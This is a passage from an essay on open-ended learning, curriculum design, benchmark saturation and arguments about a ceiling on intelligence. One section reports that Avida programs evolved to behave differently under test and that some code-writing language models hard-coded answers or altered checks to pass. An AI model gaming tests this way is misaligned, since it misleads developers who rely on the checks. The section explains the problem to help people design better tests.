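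However, more work does not always require more intelligence. Multiplying longer numbers takes more steps, but the method taught in schools works for all of them. For an agent with limited computing time, a generator stays useful only if new shortcuts help solve its new problems. The agent then has to store more of them, even though the rules behind the problems stay short. Nobody has a general method for producing such problems endlessly. The bound on K does not rule one out, because K does not account for computing time.

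### Opponents that improve

A few rules make Go a deep game, even on the standard 19×19 board. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are up to 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements. No player could store the best move for each one or search every possible continuation, so players must rely on shortcuts, which can be improved a great deal. In self-play, an agent looks for better shortcuts by playing against copies of itself.

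In self-play, the opponent is part of the learner's environment, so the environment gets harder whenever the learner improves and stays at about the right level of difficulty. Suppose each new version of an agent beats the previous one in 64% of games. If skill lies on a single scale, as the Elo rating system for chess and Go assumes, the tenth successor will beat the original 99.7% of the time. A beginner who started against that successor would lose almost every game and learn little from the results, whereas self-play raises the difficulty in steps small enough to provide feedback.

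Hughes and colleagues treat AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an open-ended system whose artifacts are the successive policies it learns. Its moves surprised human experts, who could still improve by studying them, and further training produced policies that beat even those who had studied the earlier ones. But whether AlphaGo counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play would never see anything new, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from the program because its style would be too unusual to understand.

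Self-play stalls if the copies of the agent reach perfect play. This happens quickly in noughts and crosses, and every game is then a draw. Go also has finitely many positions, but perfect play is so far away that other problems are likely to arise first.

One of these problems is that agents can cycle through strategies without improving. XLand includes a game in which purple spheres beat yellow ones, black beat purple, and yellow beat black. An agent that always holds yellow loses to a successor that has learned to hold purple, which loses to one that holds black, which loses to one that holds yellow again. Skill in this game does not lie on a single scale, so beating recent opponents does not prove progress. Playing against a mixture of earlier versions makes such cycles less likely, because a new policy has to do well against all of them. The Adaptive Agents Team used a method of this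 kind, fictitious self-play, to create partners for a version of AdA that trained with other players.

Copies of an agent can also share a weakness that neither exploits. Researchers who searched for such weaknesses found ways to beat strong Go programs modelled on AlphaZero, using strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. The programs had presumably played too few opponents who used these strategies to learn how to respond. As Hughes and colleagues point out, a system can keep producing new and learnable policies without covering all the situations that matter.

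Even without these problems, self-play at Go only produces better Go players. Wang and colleagues argue that no amount of competition at a fixed task will lead to an intelligence that can write poetry or invent mathematics. They conclude that the environment, and ultimately what it rewards, has to change along with the opponents.

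## Designing tests that keep telling agents apart

A learning process can use an environment only through a fitness test, which is any procedure that scores agents to determine which ones to keep, copy or reinforce. If two agents get the same score, the process has no basis for favoring one, even if it is much more capable. Improvement can therefore stop when the test no longer tells agents apart, even if the environment contains more to learn and the agents have unused memory. As Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) note in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, an agent learns nothing more from a fixed challenge it can already meet, and little from one far beyond its abilities.

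### How much information a test gives

If agents pass a test with probability p, one result yields at most H(p) bits of information, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.08 bits when 99% or 1% of agents pass, and zero when all pass or all fail. If one attempt in a million succeeds, that success yields about 20 bits, but the average over all attempts is about 0.00002 bits. The all-or-nothing quiz was an extreme case of this.

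H(p) is an upper limit because part of a result may be luck. If agents pass by correctly guessing a coin toss, each result carries 1 bit, but none of it is about the agents' ability. The useful information is H(p) minus the uncertainty that would remain if we already knew each agent's pass rate. If half the agents pass 75% of the time and the other half 25%, the overall pass rate is 50% and the useful information is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits per result.

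Improvements also become harder to detect as agents approach full marks. If a change doubles an agent's odds of passing, a pass rate of 50% rises to 67%, which takes about 70 attempts by each version to distinguish from chance. A pass rate of 99% rises to only 99.5%, which takes about 2,400. That is a serious problem if tests are slow, as in Raj's example of a learner that takes 25 years to test.

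### Rewarding only the final step

Avida, the system of self-copying programs, provides the clearest evidence that a test alone can stop a search. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied the evolution of EQU, a function that compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs' only built-in logic operation was NAND. EQU requires at least five NANDs, more than any of the eight simpler functions in the experiment.

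Programs received extra computing time for performing logic functions. This reward doubled with each NAND operation that a function required, from a factor of 2 for the simplest to 32 for EQU. Every population started with a program that could copy itself but performed no logic functions, and evolved for about 16,000 generations.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
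|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU had more chances to find it, trying an average of 21.5 million different genomes, compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for all nine functions. The instructions and mutation rates were the same, so the rewards must explain the difference in results. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, EQU first appeared in a program of 60 instructions and needed 35 of them. Simpler functions also used 22 of those 35, so rewarding those functions had kept useful parts in the population.

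No single simpler function was essential, since EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two the researchers left unrewarded. None of the 50 populations without intermediate rewards evolved EQU, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, so this doesn't prove that EQU can't evolve without them. Even with all the rewards, 27 of 50 populations never evolved EQU. In the population the researchers traced, the mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, yet EQU depended on it. A stricter test that removed every program less fit than its parent would have blocked this route.

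### Which task to set next

Lenski and colleagues could reward intermediate steps because they knew which simpler functions EQU might build on. A designer who doesn't know the steps needs a rule that uses the agent's results to choose tasks. Suppose a robot has attempted five tasks. Regret here is the best possible pass rate minus the robot's own.

| Task | Pass rate last round | Pass rate now | Best possible | Regret | p(1 − p) |
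|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross an open room | 99% | 99% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cross a maze with a few walls | 50% | 70% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Guess a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Find a key, then cross a maze with a locked door | 2% | 2% | 100% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Reach a goal with walls all round it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Different rules choose different tasks, and each can go wrong in its own way.

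| Rule | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target (here the locked door) | Locked door | Almost no successes to learn from |
| Graded steps | A few walls | Somebody must know the steps, and the list ends |
| Lowest score | Walled-off goal | Favours impossible tasks |
| Minimal criterion (here a pass rate of 10–90%) | A few walls and the coin toss | No pressure to do better than the minimum |
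| Novelty | Whichever task is least familiar | New tasks may be pointless |
| Learning progress | A few walls | Chance can look like progress |
| Regret | Locked door | Nobody knows the best possible result |
| Learnability, p(1 − p) | Coin toss, then a few walls | Luck can look like partial skill |

Selection by a minimal criterion keeps every candidate that is good enough instead of ranking them. In *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) summarise a talk by Ken Stanley, one of the researchers behind POET, about a simulation in which mazes evolved along with agents that solved them. An agent could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one agent solved it. Stanley also limited how many agents could reproduce by solving any one maze, because otherwise they might all have settled on the easiest. The mazes became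 more varied and more difficult. Stanley argued that rewarding only the best solutions makes a population converge too early. But he conceded that the mazes would always remain mazes, so a minimal criterion does not remove the limits of the environment.

Rewarding novelty directly is another way to prevent convergence. Stanley doubted that this explains the success of natural evolution, which doesn't reward novelty as such. In the example, a robot that had practised in thousands of mazes would find the coin toss very novel but could not get better at it.

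Some early methods for choosing training tasks used learning progress, the change in an agent's results between rounds. Choosing by learning progress correctly selects the maze with a few walls, but only if the results are measured precisely. If the robot makes 20 attempts at each task per round, its score on the coin toss will typically change by about 16 percentage points by chance, almost as much as the real improvement of 20 points in the maze. This rule also gives no reason to choose the locked door until the robot starts to improve at it, which may never happen without practice.

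### Regret as the difference between two agents

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a way to find tasks with high regret. Their system, PAIRED, trains three neural networks together. An adversary builds mazes by placing walls, a goal and a starting point. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, then attempt each maze. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which estimates the protagonist's regret.

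The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. It gets the most reward for mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Faster solutions score higher, so the easiest of these mazes give the highest reward. The difficulty should therefore rise in small steps, without the hand-chosen score limits of POET's filter.

The researchers tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts per maze. Those trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of attempts at a maze called Labyrinth and 18% at one called Maze. Agents trained against an adversary that only minimised their score succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random layouts never succeeded at either. The success rates are low, but the agents had seen no mazes like these in training.

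Dennis and colleagues also prove that if the three networks reach a suitable equilibrium, the protagonist's worst regret will be as small as possible. In tasks with a clear difference between success and failure, the protagonist will then succeed wherever success is possible, provided a single policy can. But training may never reach such an equilibrium. PAIRED also estimates regret wrongly when the antagonist isn't good enough. If both agents passed the locked-door task only 2% of the time, the estimated regret would usually be about zero, although the true regret would be 0.98.

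Choosing mazes by regret can stop an agent from learning, even when regret is measured exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes T-shaped mazes in which the goal is in either the left or the right arm, and the agent can't see which. It scores 1 if it picks the correct arm and −1 if not. An agent that knew where the goal was would always score 1, but one that has to guess averages 0, so its regret is 1 and no training can reduce it. The paper's ordinary mazes give a score of 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, so regret there never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will eventually choose only T-shaped mazes, and the agent will stop practising the ordinary ones, where it could still improve.

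Their remedy is to hold the agent's behaviour in the T-shaped mazes constant once it performs as well as it can there, then repeat the process with the remaining mazes. The coin toss would cause the same problem if a designer treated heads and tails as two separate tasks. Each task would then have a best possible pass rate of 100%, so the robot would appear to have a regret of 0.5 that it could never reduce.

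### What estimates of regret get wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible policy, and anyone who had that policy would not need to train the agent. Most methods therefore estimate regret from the agent's results and its predictions of future reward. One common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, is the agent's best score so far on a task minus its predicted score. Another, positive value loss, is the average amount by which results exceed predictions, ignoring shortfalls.

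Both estimates can easily miss the locked-door task. With a pass rate of 2%, there is a 67% chance that 20 attempts all fail. The best score so far is then zero, as it is for the impossible task, and there are no successes to exceed the robot's predictions.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (*No Regrets*, 2024) checked these estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from never solved to always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo didn't identify the levels that the agent solved only some of the time, and its scores rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss did a little better, but often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the agent predicted its rewards badly because it saw so little of its surroundings. When they restricted training to solvable levels and scored those levels by failure rate, which is close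 to true regret, the agents did well. This suggests that the estimates were the problem, rather than regret itself.

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) instead estimate regret as the reward lost when an agent reaches a point where it predicts a high reward and then fails. This helped agents learn harder tasks, including mazes with keys and locked doors. But an agent that is too optimistic will give high scores to impossible levels, so the method sets the score of any level the agent has never solved to zero. This also removes solvable levels that the agent has not yet solved.

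*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) combines positive value loss with the error of a model that predicts how the environment will change. It also gives a task credit if training on it seems to make other tasks easier. In unfamiliar mazes, agents trained this way for 10,000 updates did at least as well as agents trained by earlier methods for 20,000. However, the prediction error could be misleading in a noisy environment, because random noise can't be predicted and a task containing it would always look difficult.

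### Training on tasks the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues recommend replacing estimates of regret with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's pass rate. Here p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. Learnability is largest at a pass rate of 50% and zero when the agent always passes or always fails, like H(p). In the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing, p(1 − p) also measures how much information one question gives about a person's ability. The best tasks for training an agent may therefore also be the best for measuring its ability.

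Their method tries the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. To compare it with other methods, they took 10,000 solvable levels and found those where each trained agent did worst. They then retested each agent on its worst levels, so that bad luck in the first test would not count. In the single-robot version, all methods had similar average success over the full set because it contained many levels that every agent could solve, but agents trained with the learnability method did better on their worst levels.

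Learnability has clear limits. It is highest for the coin toss, so Rutherford and colleagues restrict it to tasks without randomness that end in success or failure. Measuring p also takes many attempts. After 25 attempts at a task with a true pass rate of 50%, the typical error is still 10 percentage points. The method works only if the random levels include some of intermediate difficulty, which becomes unlikely when the space of levels is very large. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) combines learnability with a richer source of levels, using the score to choose levels in an open-ended world.

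### Saturated tests of AI systems

Developers compare AI systems on standard tests and build on the systems that do well, so these tests also act as fitness tests. They can quickly become too easy to tell systems apart. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a set of basic maths problems on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60% and an OpenAI model scored 55% in 2021. By 2023, OpenAI's best model could solve the problems easily.

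FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI, went from launch to saturation in 14 months. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. According to 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), it then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The two sets of problems differ, but not enough to explain such a large increase. As measured by H(p), one problem gave at most 0.29 bits of information about the best model at launch and 0.16 bits at the end. The test was most informative in between, when models could solve about half the problems.

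Correcting a test's official answers can also raise the score that a perfect agent would get. If 10% of those answers are wrong, an agent that always answers correctly will score about 90%, and an improvement beyond that level may look like a failure.

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules an agent must work out by playing, has not saturated under its standard conditions. The best score was about 0.5% when ARC Prize released it in March 2026. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This score used the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers, it scored 99.9%.

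In an earlier comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it kept its reasoning between steps and condensed older material, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With these memory settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Its parameters had not changed, so its low score on the official harness did not reflect the limits of what it had learned. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure. A common harness makes it easier to compare models from different companies, but the scores still depend on both the model and the harness.

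### Finding out whose ceiling it is

An agent that gets full marks on a test may be able to solve harder problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company soon withdrew three that lacked proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Others may also contain errors. But even a few dozen correct solutions to open problems would show that the model has abilities that a test with known answers can't measure.

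Epoch AI's next test uses open problems for this reason. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. Since a computer checks the proofs, the test can measure agents that are better at mathematics than its designers. But the list is finite, and a problem that every system fails gives no information about how the systems differ.

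Recording each system's cost can keep an old test useful for longer. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows each system's score and cost per task. Two systems that solve every task are equal on a pass-or-fail test, but if one costs a tenth as much, a test with a fixed budget can still separate them. Cheaper solutions are an improvement, although they don't show that a system could solve anything harder.

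Without such measures, people may have to rely on impressions. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer, claims that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 score almost the same on several tests but differ noticeably in practical work. This is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if the tests were nearly saturated.

### Higher scores without more ability

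Selection favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the ability the test is meant to measure. Luck can also raise a score. Suppose 1,000 agents take a test on which ability and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will be about 46 points above average, but only about 23 of those points will reflect ability. Testing the best agents again on new questions corrects for this luck.

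A loophole is a bigger problem because it works every time. Suppose one agent in 1,000 happens to get full marks without doing the task. A search that tests ten agents has about a 1% chance of finding one, but a search that tests 10,000 will almost certainly find one, keep it and copy it. A more powerful search therefore makes a flawed test less reliable. Once all the agents use the loophole, they all get full marks, and the test no longer rewards improvements in ability.

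Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system test each mutant separately and remove any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because programs had evolved that copied quickly except when they received the inputs used in the test.

Developers who train language models to write software face similar problems. They often reward a model if its program passes automatic checks. Some models have learned to write programs that return the expected answers without computing them, or to change the checks. Both strategies earn the full reward, so further training reinforces them.

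Rules for choosing tasks have the same weakness. Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo can help pick the best of a set of random levels, but Mead and colleagues got poor results when they trained a level generator to maximise these estimates directly. New inputs, hidden checks and close inspection of the best agents can remove loopholes that somebody has thought of. To detect other loopholes, designers need a separate test of the same ability that is not used in selection. If scores rise on the original test but not on the separate one, the agents are probably exploiting the original test.

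## Arguments for and against a general ceiling

The limits described so far belong to particular agents, tasks and tests. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can take up Go, and a designer can replace a saturated test with a harder one. A general ceiling would be a level of intelligence that no agent could pass in any world. One argument for such a ceiling starts from memory:

1. Every physical agent has finite memory.
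2. Finite memory supports only finitely many behaviours.
3. Intelligence is the range of environments in which an agent does well.
4. Intelligence is therefore bounded.

Another starts from the environment:

1. An agent gains only the abilities that its world rewards.
2. Any world rewards only finitely many abilities.
3. Every agent's ability therefore stops growing at some point.

Neither argument works as stated, but each supports a weaker conclusion.

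### What finite memory rules out

The first two premises about memory are true of any agent at a given moment. For example, an agent with ten bits of internal state that receives and returns one bit at each step has 1,024 states and two possible observations, which makes 2,048 situations. In each situation it has 2,048 options, since it can move to any of the 1,024 states and return either bit. The number of possible agents of this kind is therefore finite, at 2,048^2,048, or 2^22,528.

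The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a single behaviour can succeed in infinitely many environments. To add two binary numbers from right to left, an agent only has to remember whether to carry a 1, so one bit of memory is enough for numbers of any length. But any agent with a fixed amount of memory will fail to multiply numbers in this way once they are long enough.

Every memory size therefore has some limit, but a single limit need not apply to all agents, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. If each increase in memory lets agents handle new environments, as it does for multiplication, the argument gives an endless series of ceilings, one for each memory size. An agent with slightly too little memory also usually does only slightly worse, as the random quiz showed.

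Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a maximum for all agents, but only because of how they constructed it. The weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, and no environment gives a total reward above 1, so no score can exceed 1. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI, the incomputable agent with the highest score, as the end of a continuum that real systems can only approach.

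An agent may be able to improve endlessly even if its score has a maximum. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score 91% against them, rising to 99% with an 800-point lead and 99.9% with a 1,200-point lead. The rating can keep rising without limit, even though the percentage can't pass 100. Whether intelligence looks bounded can therefore depend on the scale used to measure it.

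### How far away the physical limits are

If physics limited how much memory an agent could have, the argument from memory would give a single ceiling on intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits that apply to any intelligent system, including three on information. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of space can contain, Bremermann's limit restricts how fast matter can process it, and Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase it.

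| Limit | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bekenstein bound | A sphere with the mass and volume of a human brain | 2.6 × 10^42 bits |
| Bremermann's limit | A computer with the mass of the Earth, running since the Earth formed | about 10^92 bits processed |
| Landauer's principle | A brain at 37 °C that uses 20 watts | 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second |

The Bekenstein bound is 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits for a sphere of radius R that contains energy E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The brain in the example has a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a radius of 6.7 centimetres, and E includes the energy equivalent of its mass. The bound for this brain is about 6 × 10^27 times Nikolić's estimate of the brain's capacity, 4.6 × 10^14 bits. People may remember much less than that estimate. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an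 adult retains about a billion bits.

No known technology could come close to the Bekenstein bound. Storing one bit per atom is a more realistic extreme, and would let a brain-sized object hold about 10^26 bits, still some 200 billion times Nikolić's estimate.

Bremermann's limit, about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, rules out brute force for some tasks, however good the hardware. An Earth-sized computer could not have checked all 10^172 arrangements of a Go board, or all 2^500 answer sheets to find the best 500-bit summary of the quiz. But the limit doesn't rule out shortcuts, which programs already use to play Go very well.

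Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses handled ten signals a second, the brain would process 10^15 signals a second, but its energy supply would allow it to erase about 7 million times as many bits in that time. The principle also applies only to erasure, so a computer that never discarded information could in theory avoid this minimum energy use.

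This calculation weakens Li's argument that limited energy forces agents to think in symbols. Li's limit on the complexity of a mental step is the agent's power divided by kT ln 2, multiplied by the time the step takes. For a brain and a step of a tenth of a second, the limit is about 7 × 10^20 bits. This is enough to rewrite the brain's whole estimated memory more than a million times, so the limit can't explain why people use symbols.

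An agent could also add more matter, so a limit per kilogram doesn't set a final ceiling, but cosmology might. Physicists estimate that if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, the region any agent could ever interact with can hold roughly 10^122 bits. Unless this physics is wrong, there is a largest possible memory, even for all agents combined, so the first premise holds. But limits on energy, cooling or computing time, or a failure to find better designs, would almost certainly stop progress long before memory reached that size.

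The human brain's capacity is not a special point on this scale. Nikolić estimates it at about 58 terabytes, which would fit on two large hard disks. Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI will plateau near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. They point out that digital systems can run faster, hold more in working memory, and copy or share everything they have learned. This is a good argument against a memory ceiling at the human level, but storage alone doesn't make a system intelligent, and developers might still fail to find the right program.

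### Storage outside the agent

The argument from memory is based only on an agent's internal memory, but agents can also store information outside themselves. A Turing machine consists of a small control unit and an unlimited tape. In 1962, Marvin Minsky described one with seven internal states and four tape symbols that can run any program, given enough tape and time. Recording which of the seven states it is in takes less than three bits. An agent that can read and write outside itself therefore needs very little internal memory to compute anything computable, although it may be extremely slow.

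Much human ability depends on information that other people discovered. The forum post *Limits to Learning* observes that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and non-human primates seem to have reached similar limits of intelligence, and asks whether humans have really passed them. It draws on Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which attributes human success largely to culture, the skills and knowledge that accumulate over generations. In 1861, for instance, the explorers Burke and Wills died in the Australian interior although they were eating nardoo, a fern that local people knew how to prepare safely.

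An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues in 2007 supports this view. Two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantity and causes, but much better on social tasks, including learning from a demonstration. Much of an individual human's intellectual advantage over a chimpanzee may therefore come from being better able to learn what other people have discovered.

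Language models can use outside storage too. In 2022, DeepMind's RETRO model retrieved passages from a database of 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) while predicting text. It had one twenty-fifth as many parameters as GPT-3 but performed about as well on a large collection of texts. The database held some of the facts that the model would otherwise have had to store in its parameters.

A model can also write its own notes. In 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues let models save useful strategies and code for later problems without changing the models' parameters. GPT-4o's success rate in a game of making 24 from four numbers rose from 10% to 99% after it wrote and saved a program that searched for solutions. Smaller models gained less consistently, partly because they produced fewer strategies worth saving. In OpenAI's 2026 experiment with ARC-AGI-3, better memory settings tripled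 a model's score, again without changing its parameters.

How the argument from memory applies to a model with a notebook depends on whether the notebook counts as part of the agent. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, follows philosophers who regard pen and paper as part of a person's thinking. On this view, the agent is the model together with its notebook, so the argument still applies, but to a much larger memory. If we instead treat the notebook as part of the environment, the agent's own memory stays small and no longer limits what it can do.

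Swapping agents or notebooks can show how much each contributes to performance. If many different agents do equally well with the same notebook, most of the skill is in the notebook. This is probably true of the saved program for making 24, because any model able to run it would solve the game. A medical textbook is different, because most people given one still could not treat patients. For a test of general intelligence, it also matters whether the agent has to fill the notebook itself or starts with somebody else's.

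Outside storage raises the limit a great deal but doesn't remove it, because using it takes time and knowledge. A person who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years, a tiny part of RETRO's database. They would also need to know how to find the right passage, although 40 bits are enough to specify one item among a trillion. Even a machine would be delayed by distance if it sat at the centre of a memory as large as the Earth, waiting up to 0.04 seconds for each item, long enough for an ordinary processor to carry out about 100 million operations.

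### Recomputing instead of storing

An agent can also save memory by recomputing things when it needs them instead of storing them. For example, a short program can produce a billion digits of π, so the digits don't need to be stored. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) shows that such savings are possible for a large class of computations. Anything a multitape Turing machine computes in t steps can be computed with memory roughly proportional to √(t log t). The previous best result, from 1975, required t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the requirement falls from 25 billion bits to about 6 million.

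According to Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025), Williams found the idea so improbable that he assumed he had made a mistake and put the proof aside for two months. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the computation into blocks of b steps. Each block needs only the parts of the tapes that it touches, and these come either from the input or from earlier blocks.
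2. Work backwards from the last block to the blocks it depends on, and so on. This produces a tree with about t/b levels.
3. Evaluate the tree. The obvious way is to keep about b bits at each level, but this takes about t bits in all and saves nothing. An algorithm published by James Cook and Ian Mertz in 2024 instead reuses the same memory at every level, and adds only about log b bits per level to keep its place.

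The total is about b + (t/b) log b, which is close to its minimum when b is about √(t log t).

Saving this memory takes an enormous amount of time. Williams notes that Cook and Mertz's algorithm takes time exponential in b for each block it evaluates. When b is 6 million, the number of steps has roughly 2 million digits. As Communications of the ACM's *you need much less memory than time* explains, a program can reuse memory but not time, and the new simulation takes longer than the original computation. Williams also does not know how to extend the simulation to all computers that can jump to any place in memory, though it works for those whose pattern of reading and writing can be calculated in advance.

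For the argument from memory, the result means that an agent can reach conclusions through a chain of reasoning much longer than it could ever write down. But it can recompute only what follows from information it still has. The 1,000 random answers in the quiz can't be derived from anything shorter than the list itself, so an agent must store them or look them up. An agent short of time must also store many conclusions that it could otherwise recompute.

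### Does a world run out of things to reward?

The first premise of the argument from the environment is plausible if "reward" includes any feedback that an agent can learn from. But an ability that developed for one purpose can serve many others, so an environment that rewards only a few abilities can produce agents with many. For example, people can prove theorems, although proving theorems didn't help prehistoric humans have more children. Similarly, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can pursue a wide range of long-term goals must have a model of its world. The agent can then use that model for goals that were never rewarded.

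The second premise is true of simple tasks. Bennett remarks that making a person more intelligent is unlikely to improve their driving, and that intelligence does not help find meaning in random noise. The premise is much less clearly true of worlds in which an agent can set its own problems, such as mathematical statements to prove, because there will always be more problems to set.

A defender of the premise could reply that all these problems require just one ability. A short program that tries every possible proof in order of length will find a proof of any statement that has one. This reply works if time is unlimited, but an agent with limited time needs shortcuts, and there may be no end to these. In 1967, Manuel Blum proved that some computable problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another solves it much faster on all but finitely many inputs.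 A world that rewarded speed on such a problem would reward infinitely many improvements.

Blum's theorem shows that the premise doesn't hold in every possible world. But Blum constructed his problems for the proof, and no general method can find each faster program from the one before, so the theorem doesn't show that useful problems lack a fastest program or that a learner could keep improving at them.

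A finite universe contains only finitely many problems that anyone could write down. But there are about 10^1,699 strings of 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 50, whereas an Earth-sized computer at Bremermann's limit would have processed 10^92 bits in the Earth's lifetime. Even if only a tiny share of these strings are interesting statements, an agent wouldn't have time to work through them all. However, solving more problems, like multiplying ever longer numbers, doesn't necessarily make an agent more capable.

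Other agents also undermine the second premise, because it treats the world as fixed. Self-play in a fixed game such as Go can improve an agent only up to perfect play, but in trade, politics or research the participants can also change the rules and invent new activities. Even AIXI does not provide a clear upper limit in a world that contains equally capable agents. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable, so it can't recognise another AIXI as part of its world. Recent theoretical work extends the framework to worlds that contain other universal agents.

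A version of the argument might apply to present AI systems. Genewein and colleagues describe the "abstraction barrier", Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing may be confined to concepts that humans have already formed. They think it very unlikely that a modern model trained only on scientific texts written before Newton could arrive at general relativity.

The thought experiment is persuasive as a claim about training on text alone, but it doesn't show that agents couldn't learn more from the world. People with those same texts eventually reached relativity by measuring, experimenting and arguing for more than two centuries. If the hypothesis is correct, AI systems would also have to discover concepts from raw data and test them. Faster computers wouldn't shorten some of those tests, because chemical reactions and the growth of organisms take a fixed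 amount of time. This would slow progress, perhaps a great deal, but wouldn't impose a ceiling on it.

### Bounds for embodied and for very complex systems

Bennett offers a more careful defence of a limit. He starts from the fact that software's behaviour depends on the hardware that runs it. In 2015, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if the measure of intelligence uses the same universal Turing machine as AIXI. Bennett concludes that claims about the most intelligent possible software are subjective. He compares the idea of a software mind to Descartes's belief in a mind separate from the body, and proposes a theory in which the agent is part of the environment.

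In his theory, an agent's body or computer determines its vocabulary, the finite set of facts it can express. A task specifies which responses are correct in each situation, and a policy is a statement that rules out some responses. Intelligence is the ability to find, from few examples, a policy that also works in new situations.

Suppose a robot has learned that it may walk on carpet and wood but not on ice. The policies "never walk on ice" and "walk only on carpet or wood" both fit its experience. The first is weaker, in Bennett's terminology, because it leaves more options open on surfaces the robot hasn't seen, such as tiles. Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest policy that fits the examples has the best chance of working in new cases. An agent therefore reaches the upper bound when its vocabulary allows the weakest correct policies and it chooses the weakest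 of these.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends it by saying that nothing in the environment favours one goal over another. But the same physical laws apply to many tasks, so facts about one surface are often relevant to another. A robot that knew why ice is slippery might rightly avoid wet tiles, although the rule "never walk on ice" permits walking on them. Even so, choosing weak policies instead of simple ones can help in practice. In experiments Bennett cites from his earlier work, it improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500%.

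In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) justifies finite vocabularies on the grounds that a bounded system holds a finite amount of information, which is also the basis of the argument from memory. He also argues that complexity isn't an objective property. If a vocabulary had a separate word for every possible fact, each behaviour would have a one-word description, so all behaviours would be equally simple. This is a good reason not to treat the complexity of the world as a fixed number that limits the intelligence of its inhabitants.

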